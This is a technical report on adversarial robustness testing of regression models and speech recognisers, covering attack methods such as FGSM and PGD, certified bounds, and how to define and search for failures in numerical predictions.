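# Adversarial robustness testing of regression and speech-recognition models

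## What adversarial testing assumes, and what numbers and speech change

Adversarial testing measures how badly a machine-learning model can fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. The tester takes an input, searches for a small change that makes the model's output wrong, and counts how often the search succeeds over many inputs. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and the change a perturbation, written δ. They developed most of the methods for image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list (cat, truck, frog). This report covers regression models, which output a number such as a house price, and speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text. Testers have mostly applied the image methods to both, but the methods suit these models less well than one might expect from the shared formulas.

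Random noise is a poor substitute for the directed search that an attacker, or a tester acting as one, would carry out. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one random disturbance in a billion, a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

### The standard test of a classifier

The tester first writes down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks a particular one. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and a black-box attacker does not. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how any defence works. They argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, because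 an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

Next comes the budget, ε, the largest perturbation the test allows. Testers usually measure size with a vector norm, and two are common:

- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single input value.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change.

The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. This lets every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, change by up to 8 steps at once. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that an L2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, 25 steps in each of a hundred, or 8 in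 each of a thousand. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that the benchmark's usual L2 test permits. A value of ε therefore means little without the norm and the scale of the input.

Then the search. Every classifier comes with a loss L, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower it. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it:

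maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x the input and y the correct label. The cheapest way to attempt this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each input value raises the loss. The method moves each value the full distance ε in that direction.

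Goodfellow and colleagues explained why the crude one-step method works by considering a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are n inputs, the weights have average magnitude m, and each input can change by at most the budget ε, the best perturbation shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single change gets bigger. Random noise lacks this effect because its changes to the sum cancel on average. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25 (pixel values running from 0 to 1), the one-step method raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

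One step is exact only if the loss is close to a straight slope across the whole budget, and for deep networks it often isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For L-infinity, Π clips each value to within ε of the original. For L2, attackers usually step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and Π shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. The tester can also start from several random points inside the budget and keep the worst result.

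PGD became the default largely because of an experiment by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment tested image classifiers on two small benchmarks, so its result does not necessarily hold for networks that take audio as input.

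FGSM is still used mainly as a sanity check. Carlini and colleagues warn against using it alone because some defences stop it through gradient masking, which makes the gradient near the input useless for finding damaging inputs but doesn't remove those inputs.

Finally, the tester reports robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model gets right under every attack tried, alongside accuracy on unmodified inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, standardises this measurement with AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, an ordinarily trained network gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0.0% of attacked ones. The top entry in April 2026 got 93.68% of clean images right and 73.71% of attacked ones.

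Those two figures don't show how much clean accuracy a robust model loses relative to an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Depending on the benchmark, the robust models averaged 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary model. The gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points against ordinary models of the same or a related design, so part of the larger gap comes from weaker architectures rather than robustness training.

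### Why attacks and proofs bound robustness from opposite sides

An attack that succeeds settles the matter for that input. An attack that fails leaves it open, because a better search might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and every further attack can only lower it. Entries on RobustBench show how far it can drop:

| CIFAR-10 model, L-infinity budget of about 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best attack known |
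|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| k-Winners-Take-All DenseNet-121 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Verifiably robust 5-layer network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |

Bunzel lists the model in the first row as the most robust, based on its 75.28%, but the lower figure puts it second.

A bound can also be loose because of the software. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, benchmarked 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. One strong attack, a variant of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library's implementation and 26% in another's. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A tester who used the second library would have reported the same model as more robust.

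A proof works from the other side. It establishes that no perturbation within the budget changes the output for a given input. Exact methods decide every case but, as of 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of none that scaled past moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods scale better and sometimes decline to certify an input that is in fact safe. The share of inputs that a conservative method certifies as correct is therefore a lower bound:

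proved share ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

In the last row of the table, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet, which is rare. The proved share for that network is 32.24%, and its true robust accuracy lies within an interval of 0.4 points. However, its clean accuracy is lower, as the table shows. For larger networks, Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and certified 49% accuracy on the large ImageNet benchmark at an L2 budget of 0.5. This was a major advance in 2019, but it applies only to the images tested because, as Carlini and colleagues note, a proof for one set of inputs carries no guarantee for any other.

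### Models that output a number

A regression model maps an input to a real number ŷ, which the tester compares with the true value y. The two usual losses are the squared error, (y − ŷ)², and the absolute error, |y − ŷ|. Under squared error, a prediction that misses by 50 counts a hundred times as much as one that misses by 5, and under absolute error it counts ten times as much. Training on squared error pulls predictions towards the average outcome, while training on absolute error pulls them towards the median. For a single input, the same perturbation is worst under both losses, because both grow with the distance between ŷ and y. Over a whole test set, the choice of loss can matter a lot, because a few very large misses can dominate the mean squared error.

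Attack formulas for classifiers also work for regression if the classification loss is replaced with a regression loss. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, used squared error and ran FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on normalised inputs. Their models predicted targets including Boston house prices, the position of a CT scan slice along the body and the wear on a ship's gas turbine. Because a numerical prediction has no label boundary to cross, they compared mean squared error with and without the attack instead of measuring robust accuracy.

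### How a speech recogniser turns sound into text

A recording is a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes Whisper, a recogniser that takes 16,000 readings a second in 30-second segments, or 480,000 numbers per segment. Whisper cuts each segment into overlapping frames 25 milliseconds long, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much of each frame's energy falls into each of 80 frequency bands. A neural network called an encoder then converts the frames into a sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, each of which also reflects the sounds around it. Some other encoders, such as wav2vec 2.0, learn directly from the waveform instead of from frequency bands.

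Turning vectors into text is hard because the training data pair a recording with a transcript but do not mark which letter belongs to which moment. Hannun (2017) explains this alignment problem in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, a guide to the method that Graves et al. (2006) introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*. At every frame, a CTC model outputs a probability for each character and for an extra "blank" symbol. To get the text, one merges repeated characters and then drops the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat". A double letter needs a blank in the middle, or the two letters would merge.

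Many frame-by-frame labellings collapse to the same text, so the model adds up their probabilities:

P(text | audio) = Σ over labellings that collapse to the text of Πₜ p(labelₜ | audio)

In this formula, Πₜ means a product over frames. The CTC loss is −log of this sum. For example, if two frames each give "a" a probability of 0.6 and blank 0.4, three labellings yield the text "a": "aa" (0.36), "a-" (0.24) and "-a" (0.24). Their probabilities add up to 0.84, and the remaining 0.16 is the probability of an empty transcript. *CR-CTC* (2024) describes the simplification behind the product, which is that the model predicts each frame independently of the others, given the audio.

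Whisper uses an encoder-decoder design instead. A second network, the decoder, produces the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes the probability of each token as

P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

where h stands for the encoder's vectors and c for prompt tokens that specify the task. The training loss adds up −log of this probability over the correct transcript. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, a single early mistake can throw off what follows. The decoder also decides when to stop, so the length of the transcript has no fixed tie to the length of the recording.

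Both designs are in current use. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a family of recognisers with either a single CTC layer or a Transformer decoder on top of a wav2vec 2.0 encoder. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured members of that family in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, with figures from March 2026. Across five European languages, the 7-billion-parameter CTC version had a word error rate (roughly, the share of words it gets wrong) of 5.84% and ran at 155 times real time. The decoder version had an error rate of 4.39% and ran at 21 times real time. Among the open models on the leaderboard, 26 had CTC decoders, 44 had Transformer or language-model decoders, and 8 were transducers, which extend CTC so that each prediction also depends on the text so far.

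This whole pipeline is differentiable, so an attacker can compute the gradient of either loss back through the decoder, encoder and frequency bands to each reading of the waveform. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran PGD on CTC and encoder-decoder recognisers with the same maximisation that image researchers use.

### Four assumptions that weaken

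The classifier test treats failure as a yes-or-no event. In *Position*, a paper about attacks on language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit early work on images with this clarity and argue that success is much harder to define for free-form text. Transcription has a milder version of this problem because a reference transcript exists. Errors in both regression and transcription vary in severity. A price estimate can be off by fifty dollars or fifty thousand, and dropping "not" from a transcript usually changes the meaning more than dropping "the".

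Adversarial testing also assumes that the correct answer stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. Carlini and colleagues give this as the reason for keeping budgets small, and it is hard to dispute for a photograph of a cat. Nguyen and Raff adopt the assumption for regression but concede in a footnote that it is not strictly true. Adding a little floor area to a house, for example, also raises its real price.

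The third assumption is that a perturbation's norm reflects how noticeable it is to people. Mądry and colleagues chose their perturbation set to approximate visual similarity and called for better measures even for images. Olivier and Raj report that norms match human hearing poorly. For example, a listener can miss a faint hiss during a loud vowel but hear the same hiss clearly in the pause that follows.

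A leaderboard needs one attack, or one fixed set of attacks, to rank all models fairly. Carlini and colleagues argue that no attack is strongest against every model, and the MeanSparse entry shows that this is a problem even on the best-studied image benchmark. The ranking of speech recognisers can reverse when the attack changes. Olivier and Raj found Transformer models harder to break than an older recurrent design under PGD, but easier to break under a targeted attack.

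## Deciding what counts as a failure for a numerical prediction

Almost any perturbation changes a regression model's output, often by a harmless amount, so the tester has to choose a reference value and how far the output may move from it. The field has no standard choice. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* that regression has no formal definition of an attack.

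### Attacked error and deviation

Testers use two distances. The attacked error is the distance from the model's output on the perturbed input to the recorded true value y. The deviation is the distance from that same output to the clean prediction f(x), which is the model's output on the unmodified input. For a budget ε the worst cases are:

- Worst attacked error: E(x, y) = max |f(x + δ) − y| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
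- Worst deviation: D(x) = max |f(x + δ) − f(x)| over the same δ

E and D differ by at most the clean error |f(x) − y|, so they are nearly equal for an accurate model but can differ greatly for an inaccurate one.

Deviation does not measure accuracy. A model that outputs the same number for every input has a deviation of zero. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the equivalent point that a classifier that always predicts one class is perfectly consistent but mostly wrong. Deviation also registers a failure when an attack happens to move a wrong prediction to the correct value.

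Deviation has the advantage of not requiring true values. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, trained an image generator to add fog to road scenes so that a model's predicted steering angle would change by at least a chosen amount. The average change was nearly 1 radian, or almost 60 degrees. They didn't need the correct angle for any foggy image because they assumed that a human would steer the same way with or without the fog.

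Attacked error has the opposite weakness of mixing inaccuracy with sensitivity. Yu and colleagues describe robustness in terms of deviation, but their attacks maximise the error against y, and they report root mean squared error (RMSE). Their model for predicting the rotation of handwritten digits had an RMSE of about 4 on clean images and 5.02 under FGSM. Most of that 5.02 was present without the attack, and the figure doesn't show how far the predictions moved.

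### A linear example

For the model f(x) = 3a − 2b + c with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, an attacker raises the output the most by adding 0.1 to a, subtracting 0.1 from b and adding 0.1 to c. The output rises by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. Reversing all three changes lowers it by 0.6, so the worst deviation is 0.6 at every input.

Now suppose the clean prediction is 0.5 too high. The attack makes it 1.1 too high, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.21. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, proved the general rule for linear models:

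worst squared error = (|f(x) − y| + ε · ‖w‖_q)²

Here w is the list of weights, and q depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. For an L-infinity budget, ‖w‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 6. For an L2 budget, it is the ordinary length of w, √14 or about 3.74. An L2 budget of 0.1 would move the output by only 0.37 and raise the squared error to 0.76.

The rise in squared error is a poor measure of sensitivity. Of the 0.96 increase above, 0.36 is the square of the shift and the other 0.60 is a cross term, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6, that depends on how wrong the model already was. If the clean prediction is off by 2, the same shift of 0.6 raises the squared error from 4 to 6.76, an increase almost three times as large. Absolute error doesn't have this problem in a linear model, because it rises by 0.6 in both cases.

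### Turning a distance into pass or fail

A tolerance, τ, is the largest movement or error that the tester accepts. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, used one to define robustness for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. They call a model (ε, δ)-robust at an input x, with δ as their symbol for the tolerance. In the notation used here, the condition is

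|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ τ for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < ε

For a whole test set, they report ρ, the share of inputs that meet this condition. Their software searches for a counterexample using slightly different boundaries. It permits a perturbation of exactly ε and counts a shift of exactly τ as a violation. The difference hardly matters for a smooth model, but a tree model's output moves in jumps, so a tester should state how the test treats values exactly equal to ε or τ.

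A Gaussian process outputs a bell curve for each input, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, define robustness for these models as bounded variation of the mean, μ:

|μ(x*) − μ(x)| ≤ τ for every x in T

T is a closed, bounded region around the test input x*, such as the usual norm ball or a box in which only some of the inputs vary. Checking the condition requires only the smallest and largest values of the mean inside T. The condition does not depend on the variance, so an attack that made the model far too confident without changing the mean would not count as a failure. Such attacks are plausible, since *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes some that steer the whole predicted distribution towards one the attacker has chosen.

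Both definitions limit deviation. Applying the tolerance to attacked error instead gives a regression form of robust accuracy:

robust accuracy(ε, τ) = share of test inputs with E(x, y) ≤ τ

As with classifiers, a figure obtained by attack is only an upper bound.

The choice of error threshold τ can change which model appears more robust. Suppose that on four test inputs, model A has worst-case errors under attack of 1, 1, 1 and 9, while model B has 3 on each. At τ = 2, A's robust accuracy is 75% and B's is 0%. At τ = 4, A's is still 75%, but B's is 100%. The mean of these errors is 3 for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them.

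Plotting robust accuracy over a range of tolerances avoids having to choose a single one. *Regression Error Characteristic Curves* (Bi and Bennett, 2003) introduced this kind of plot for ordinary regression, with the tolerance on the horizontal axis and the share of predictions within it on the vertical axis. The area above the curve estimates the average error. A tester can draw one curve from the clean errors and another from the worst error found for each input under attack. The vertical gap between the curves is the accuracy lost to the attack at each tolerance.

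The curve's shape is also informative. *auditor* (2018), a paper on a software package for diagnosing models, describes a curve that stays low and then climbs steeply as a sign of bias, since many predictions are off by a similar amount. An attack can produce the same shape. If the linear model above predicted perfectly on clean inputs, its curve under attack would stay at 0% up to τ = 0.6 and then jump to 100%.

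*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends a similar curve for classifiers, with the budget ε on the horizontal axis. In regression both ε and τ can vary, so a readable compromise is to plot one curve over τ for each of a few budgets, including ε = 0.

A tester who has to name a single tolerance should do so before the test. *Teaching an LLM agent to fit XRR curves with X-Ray Calc 3* (2026), which is not about attacks, gives an example of this practice and of one way it can go wrong. An expert fixed six tolerances before judging an AI agent's analysis of X-ray measurements of thin films. One required calculated peak heights to be between 0.75 and 1.25 times the measured ones. The expert's own two reference analyses had ratios from 0.69 to 1.76, so parts of them would have failed. In an adversarial test, even a perfect model would fail before the attack began if τ were smaller than the error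 in the recorded true values.

### When the correct answer moves

Attacked error keeps the label y fixed while the input changes. Suppose the model f(x) = 3a − 2b + c is exactly the true function. Its clean error is zero, the attack moves its output by 0.6, and the squared error against the fixed label is 0.36. But the true value also moves by 0.6, so the model is still exactly correct at the perturbed input, even though its robust accuracy at τ = 0.5 is 0%. A model that always outputs 0 would have a lower attacked error on every input whose true value is within 0.6 of zero.

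Whether the 0.36 is a fault depends on whether the perturbation represents a real change in the thing being measured or a false record of it. If an owner really adds floor area to a house, the frozen label is out of date. But if a seller lies about the floor area, the old value is still correct, and even a perfect formula will give a wrong answer from the false input. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) studies this kind of manipulation, including false information that inflates a property valuation. The frozen label is therefore usually the right one for tampered records and sensor readings.

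For classification, *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates definitions of failure that compare the attacked prediction with the true label at the new input from those that require only that the prediction changed. The two agree if the original prediction was correct and no allowed perturbation can change the true label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier gives the same label before and after it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) applies a similar rule to synthetic data by recomputing the true class after each attack.

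That rule is too strict for regression, where nearly every perturbation changes the true value a little. In the linear example it would permit only perturbations that satisfy 3Δa − 2Δb + Δc = 0. A better fit is to let the answer move and measure the error at the new input, with f* as the true function:

max |f(x + δ) − f*(x + δ)| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Suppose the true function is 3a − 2b + c and the model has learned 3a − 2b + 2c. At an input with c = 1, the clean error is 1. If the label stays fixed when the input is perturbed, the worst error is 1.7, because the model's output can move by 0.7. If the correct answer is recalculated for the perturbed input, the worst error is 1.1, because the model is oversensitive only to c. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) argues for a similar change to the definition of robust error, because the usual definition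 has the paradoxical result that the true data distribution does not count as the most robust model of itself.

Testers rarely have f*. They can get it from a simulator or a physical formula, but not from a table of past house sales. Without it, the best option is a budget small enough that the true value hardly changes. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that if the true function is constant within the budget, it is also the best possible model under the worst-case squared loss, and the paradox disappears. If the true value can change by up to M, the error measured against the original true value differs by at most M from the error measured against the new one. The choice between them therefore matters little when the tolerance is well above M.

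### How the adversarial losses compare

*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) sets out four losses that make different assumptions about the correct answer and about what the attacker knows. The paper treats each recorded value as y = f*(x) + noise. The last column below shows the result of applying each loss to the perfect linear model, using squared error and no noise.

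| Loss | What the attacked prediction is compared with | What the attacker must know | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen true function | f*(x), the true function at the original input | The model and f* | 0.36 |
| Output-aware | y, the recorded value | The model and y | 0.36 |
| TRADES-style | f(x), the clean prediction, with the clean error added on | The model | 0.36 |
| Distribution shift | A new answer drawn at the perturbed input | The model and the data distribution | 0 |

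TRADES is a training method that balances clean error against deviation, and the table gives them equal weight.

The first two losses differ when the recorded values are noisy. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the perfect model has a clean squared error of 0.25. An attacker who can't see y raises this to 0.61 on average. One who can see y pushes each prediction further from the recorded value, which raises the average to about 1.09. Peng and Yang argue that in practice neither attacker nor defender usually has the future value. But a tester who runs PGD against a labelled test set computes the output-aware loss, and so assumes an attacker who knows more than many real ones do.

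For squared error, after subtracting the noise variance, the TRADES-style loss is between half and five times the frozen-truth loss. A model with a very low value of one must therefore have a low value of the other. But the range spans a factor of ten, so the order of two models in a ranking can easily depend on which loss is used.

Only the distribution-shift loss lets the correct answer change with the input. Peng and Yang cite earlier proofs that a suitable loss of this type is always at least as large as the output-aware loss. That can't hold if the answer is redrawn at the new input, because in the table the distribution-shift loss is then 0 and the output-aware loss is 0.36. It does hold if the shift can move an input while keeping its old answer, but then the label is fixed again.

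Most theorists still keep the true value at the original input as the target after the input is perturbed. Peng and Yang (2026) do so in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, as does *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026). As a result, for smooth true functions, the best achievable worst-case loss includes a term that grows with ε², which no amount of training data removes. Part of the error under attack in these results therefore comes from the slope of the true function.

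### Harm on one side

Squared and absolute error treat a prediction that is 20 too high like one that is 20 too low. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), on forecasting the remaining life of combat aircraft engines, explains why that is wrong for engines: an overestimate is a flight-safety risk, while an underestimate mainly costs some early maintenance. For a flood level or a braking distance, the underestimate is the dangerous one. The tester can measure the two sides separately and give each its own tolerance:

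- Worst overestimate: max f(x + δ) − y
- Worst underestimate: y − min f(x + δ)

A tester who changes the score also has to change the attack. In the linear example, the clean prediction was 0.5 too high, and the squared-error attack made it 1.1 too high. If underestimates are the danger, the tester needs an attack that lowers the prediction, which in this example leaves it 0.1 too low. A tester who ran only the squared-error attack would miss that underestimate.

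*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) attacks models that make numerical predictions from brain signals. It fixes a one-sided error t, rather than the size of the perturbation, and searches for the smallest perturbation that moves the output to at least y + t, or to at most y − t. This suits a tester who knows what error would be dangerous but has no obvious limit to set on the perturbation.

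Tolerance curves also need to separate overestimates from underestimates. *Binarised Regression with Instance-Varying Costs* (2020) points out that Bi and Bennett's curve assumes errors in either direction matter equally. Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems*, plots total overestimation against total underestimation and traces a curve by varying a constant added to all the predictions. Subtracting a large enough constant from every engine-life forecast would eliminate overestimates, so the forecasts would pass any test for them but be useless. A one-sided result should therefore be reported with the error on the other side.

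Engine researchers often use a single score that penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) gives a formula in which an overestimate of d adds e^(d/10) − 1 to the total and an underestimate of the same size adds e^(d/13) − 1. An error of 50 therefore adds about 147 if it is an overestimate and about 46 if it is an underestimate. The exponential makes the total very sensitive to outliers, so one badly corrupted forecast can add more to it than hundreds of good ones.

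### Targeted values and intervals

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, sort attacks on regression models into three types by goal. An untargeted attack makes the error as large as possible. A targeted attack brings the output as close as possible to a value the attacker chooses. A semi-targeted attack makes the error large while meeting constraints on the output, such as staying between a lower and an upper limit.

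A constrained attack succeeds if the model's output lands in an interval from a to b. This type was introduced because an untargeted attack can produce an absurd forecast that an operator would spot immediately, while a wrong but plausible forecast may do more damage. The interval also gives the tester a clear criterion for success. A targeted attack on a real-valued output has no such criterion until the tester adds one, because the output will almost never equal the target exactly. The tester can accept any output within τ of the target, which turns the goal into an interval, or report the remaining distance, as *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* does with the RMSE between the attacked mean and its target.

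### Units and relative error

Regression models are often trained on rescaled targets, so a tolerance can't be interpreted without knowing the scale. *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling* (2026) applies the engine score, with the same constants of 10 and 13, to the remaining life of bearings on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible error, 1, then gets a penalty of 0.105 for an overestimate and 0.080 for an underestimate. Over this range the exponential is almost a straight line, so most of the extra penalty for large overestimates is lost. A tester should convert errors back to hours, dollars or degrees before applying a tolerance or a score with fixed constants.

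An absolute tolerance accepts a prediction if |f(x + δ) − y| ≤ τ, while a relative one accepts it if |f(x + δ) − y| ≤ τ·|y|. Relative error suits quantities that vary over a wide range, such as house prices, where an error of $20,000 is trivial for a mansion but serious for a small flat. It works poorly when y is near zero, because the permitted error also approaches zero. For quantities that can't be negative, a prediction can be at most 100% too low but any percentage too high, so an attack that maximises relative error will tend to produce overestimates.

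*SARNet* (2025) scores bearing-life forecasts by percentage error and deliberately penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. A perfect forecast earns 1, and the score falls to one half at a 5% overestimate or a 20% underestimate. A 5% error is five hours when a bearing has 100 hours left, but only three minutes when it has one hour left, which is probably finer than any maintenance crew needs. A common fix is to accept errors up to a fixed amount or a percentage, whichever is larger.

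### Matching the measure to the use

| Use | Suitable measure | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered records or sensor readings, with true values available | Robust accuracy from attacked error, plotted over τ | τ should exceed the error in the recorded values |
| No true values, or a requirement that outputs be stable | Deviation within τ | Needs a separate check on clean accuracy |
| Real changes to the thing being measured | Error against the true function at the new input | Needs a simulator or formula |
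| One direction of error is dangerous | Worst overestimate and worst underestimate, each with its own τ | The attack must search in both directions |
| Fraud or market manipulation | Share of inputs pushed into the attacker's interval | The interval must be fixed in advance |

A tester doesn't have to choose one definition of failure before running the attacks. For each input, the tester can search once for the lowest output within the perturbation budget and once for the highest, and save both. Subtraction then gives the worst deviation, the attacked error and both one-sided errors. A continuous model can also produce every value between the two extremes, so the same pair shows whether an attacker can move the output into a given interval. If the correct answer changes with the input, measuring the worst error needs a separate search, because the largest error may occur where the output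 is neither the lowest nor the highest.

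## Searching for the worst input to a model that outputs one number

For most neural networks, a tester can't calculate the exact highest and lowest outputs within the budget and has to search for them, usually with PGD.

Little published guidance exists on searching for the worst input to a regression model. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review of attacks on tabular data, found that 58 of the 61 attacks it covered addressed classification. In theory, a tester can adapt those attacks to regression by changing the objective function. But the two most obvious replacements, squared deviation and squared error, each have a fault that can make a fragile model look robust.

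### Raising and lowering the output

The simplest approach uses the model's output itself as the objective and runs PGD twice:

- Highest output: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ f(xₜ)) )
- Lowest output: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ f(xₜ)) )

These are the L-infinity steps of the classifier attack, with the output f in place of the loss. The L2 version changes in the same way. The tester should record the clean prediction and the output at every step, then keep the most extreme value, because the last step isn't always the best.

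Searching for both the highest and the lowest prediction takes twice as much computation as searching for one. If the attacker gains only from a high prediction, like the property sellers in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, the tester can skip the search for the lowest. Many published tests also run only one search, but on a squared loss.

### Squared deviation is flat at the clean input

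Suppose the tester maximises the squared deviation, (f(x + δ) − f(x))². Its gradient with respect to δ is

2 · (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · ∇f(x + δ)

At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero. The one-step attack (FGSM) then moves each input by ε · sign(0) = 0 and returns the clean input, so the measured deviation is zero for every model, however fragile. PGD fails in the same way if it starts at the clean input, no matter how many steps it takes. Using absolute deviation instead doesn't help, because it has a corner at zero and most software sets the slope there to zero.

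*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) describes the same problem for classifiers, using a measure of how far the output probabilities move. It solves the problem by looking for the direction in which this measure curves upwards most sharply. Power iteration estimates that direction by multiplying a random vector by the matrix of second derivatives, and one multiplication was enough in practice. For a model with one output, the matrix is 2∇f∇fᵀ, so a single multiplication turns almost any random vector into a multiple of ∇f, the gradient of the output. A tester can get the same direction more easily by computing that gradient directly.

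A random starting point also avoids the flat spot, but it determines whether the search raises or lowers the output. If the random change raises the output, raising it further increases the squared deviation fastest, so a single run explores only one direction.

### Squared error follows the existing mistake

Now suppose the tester maximises the squared error against the true value, (f(x + δ) − y)². The sign of its gradient is

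sign(f(x + δ) − y) · sign(∇f(x + δ))

Each step of a gradient search raises the output if it is above the target y and lowers it if it is below. This is the right choice for a linear model. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) proves that the worst perturbation in linear regression follows the sign of the residual, f(x) − y, whatever norm limits the perturbation. If the residual is zero, two opposite perturbations are equally bad, but a gradient search from the clean input finds neither because the gradient is also zero.

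Networks aren't linear, and following the residual can lead away from the largest error. Take a model with one input, a budget of 0.1, a true value of 10 and the output

f(x + δ) = 10.5 + 5δ − 50 · max(0, −δ − 0.02)

This function has a gentle slope that becomes eleven times steeper once δ falls below −0.02. Networks that use the common ReLU unit are also made of straight pieces joined in this way. The clean prediction is 0.5 too high, so the squared-error attack raises it further and stops at δ = 0.1, where the output is 11 and the error is 1. It misses the larger error of 4 at δ = −0.1, where the output is 6.

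Random starts only partly solve the problem. The search lowers the output only if it starts where the output is already below 10, as it is at about 36% of starting points, so five random starts would all miss the larger error about 10% of the time. A separate run that lowers f finds this error from the clean input, without needing a random start.

Opposite perturbations can have unequal effects even in very simple models. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that, in a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, a perturbation pointing towards the decision boundary changes the probabilities more than an opposite perturbation of equal length.

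### Starting points, steps and convergence

If the objective has a useful gradient at the clean input, the starting point often matters little. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) ran a seven-step attack on a robust image classifier and measured a robust accuracy of 43.2% from random starts and 43.27% from the clean input. Restarts are still worthwhile for a model whose output has several peaks within the budget.

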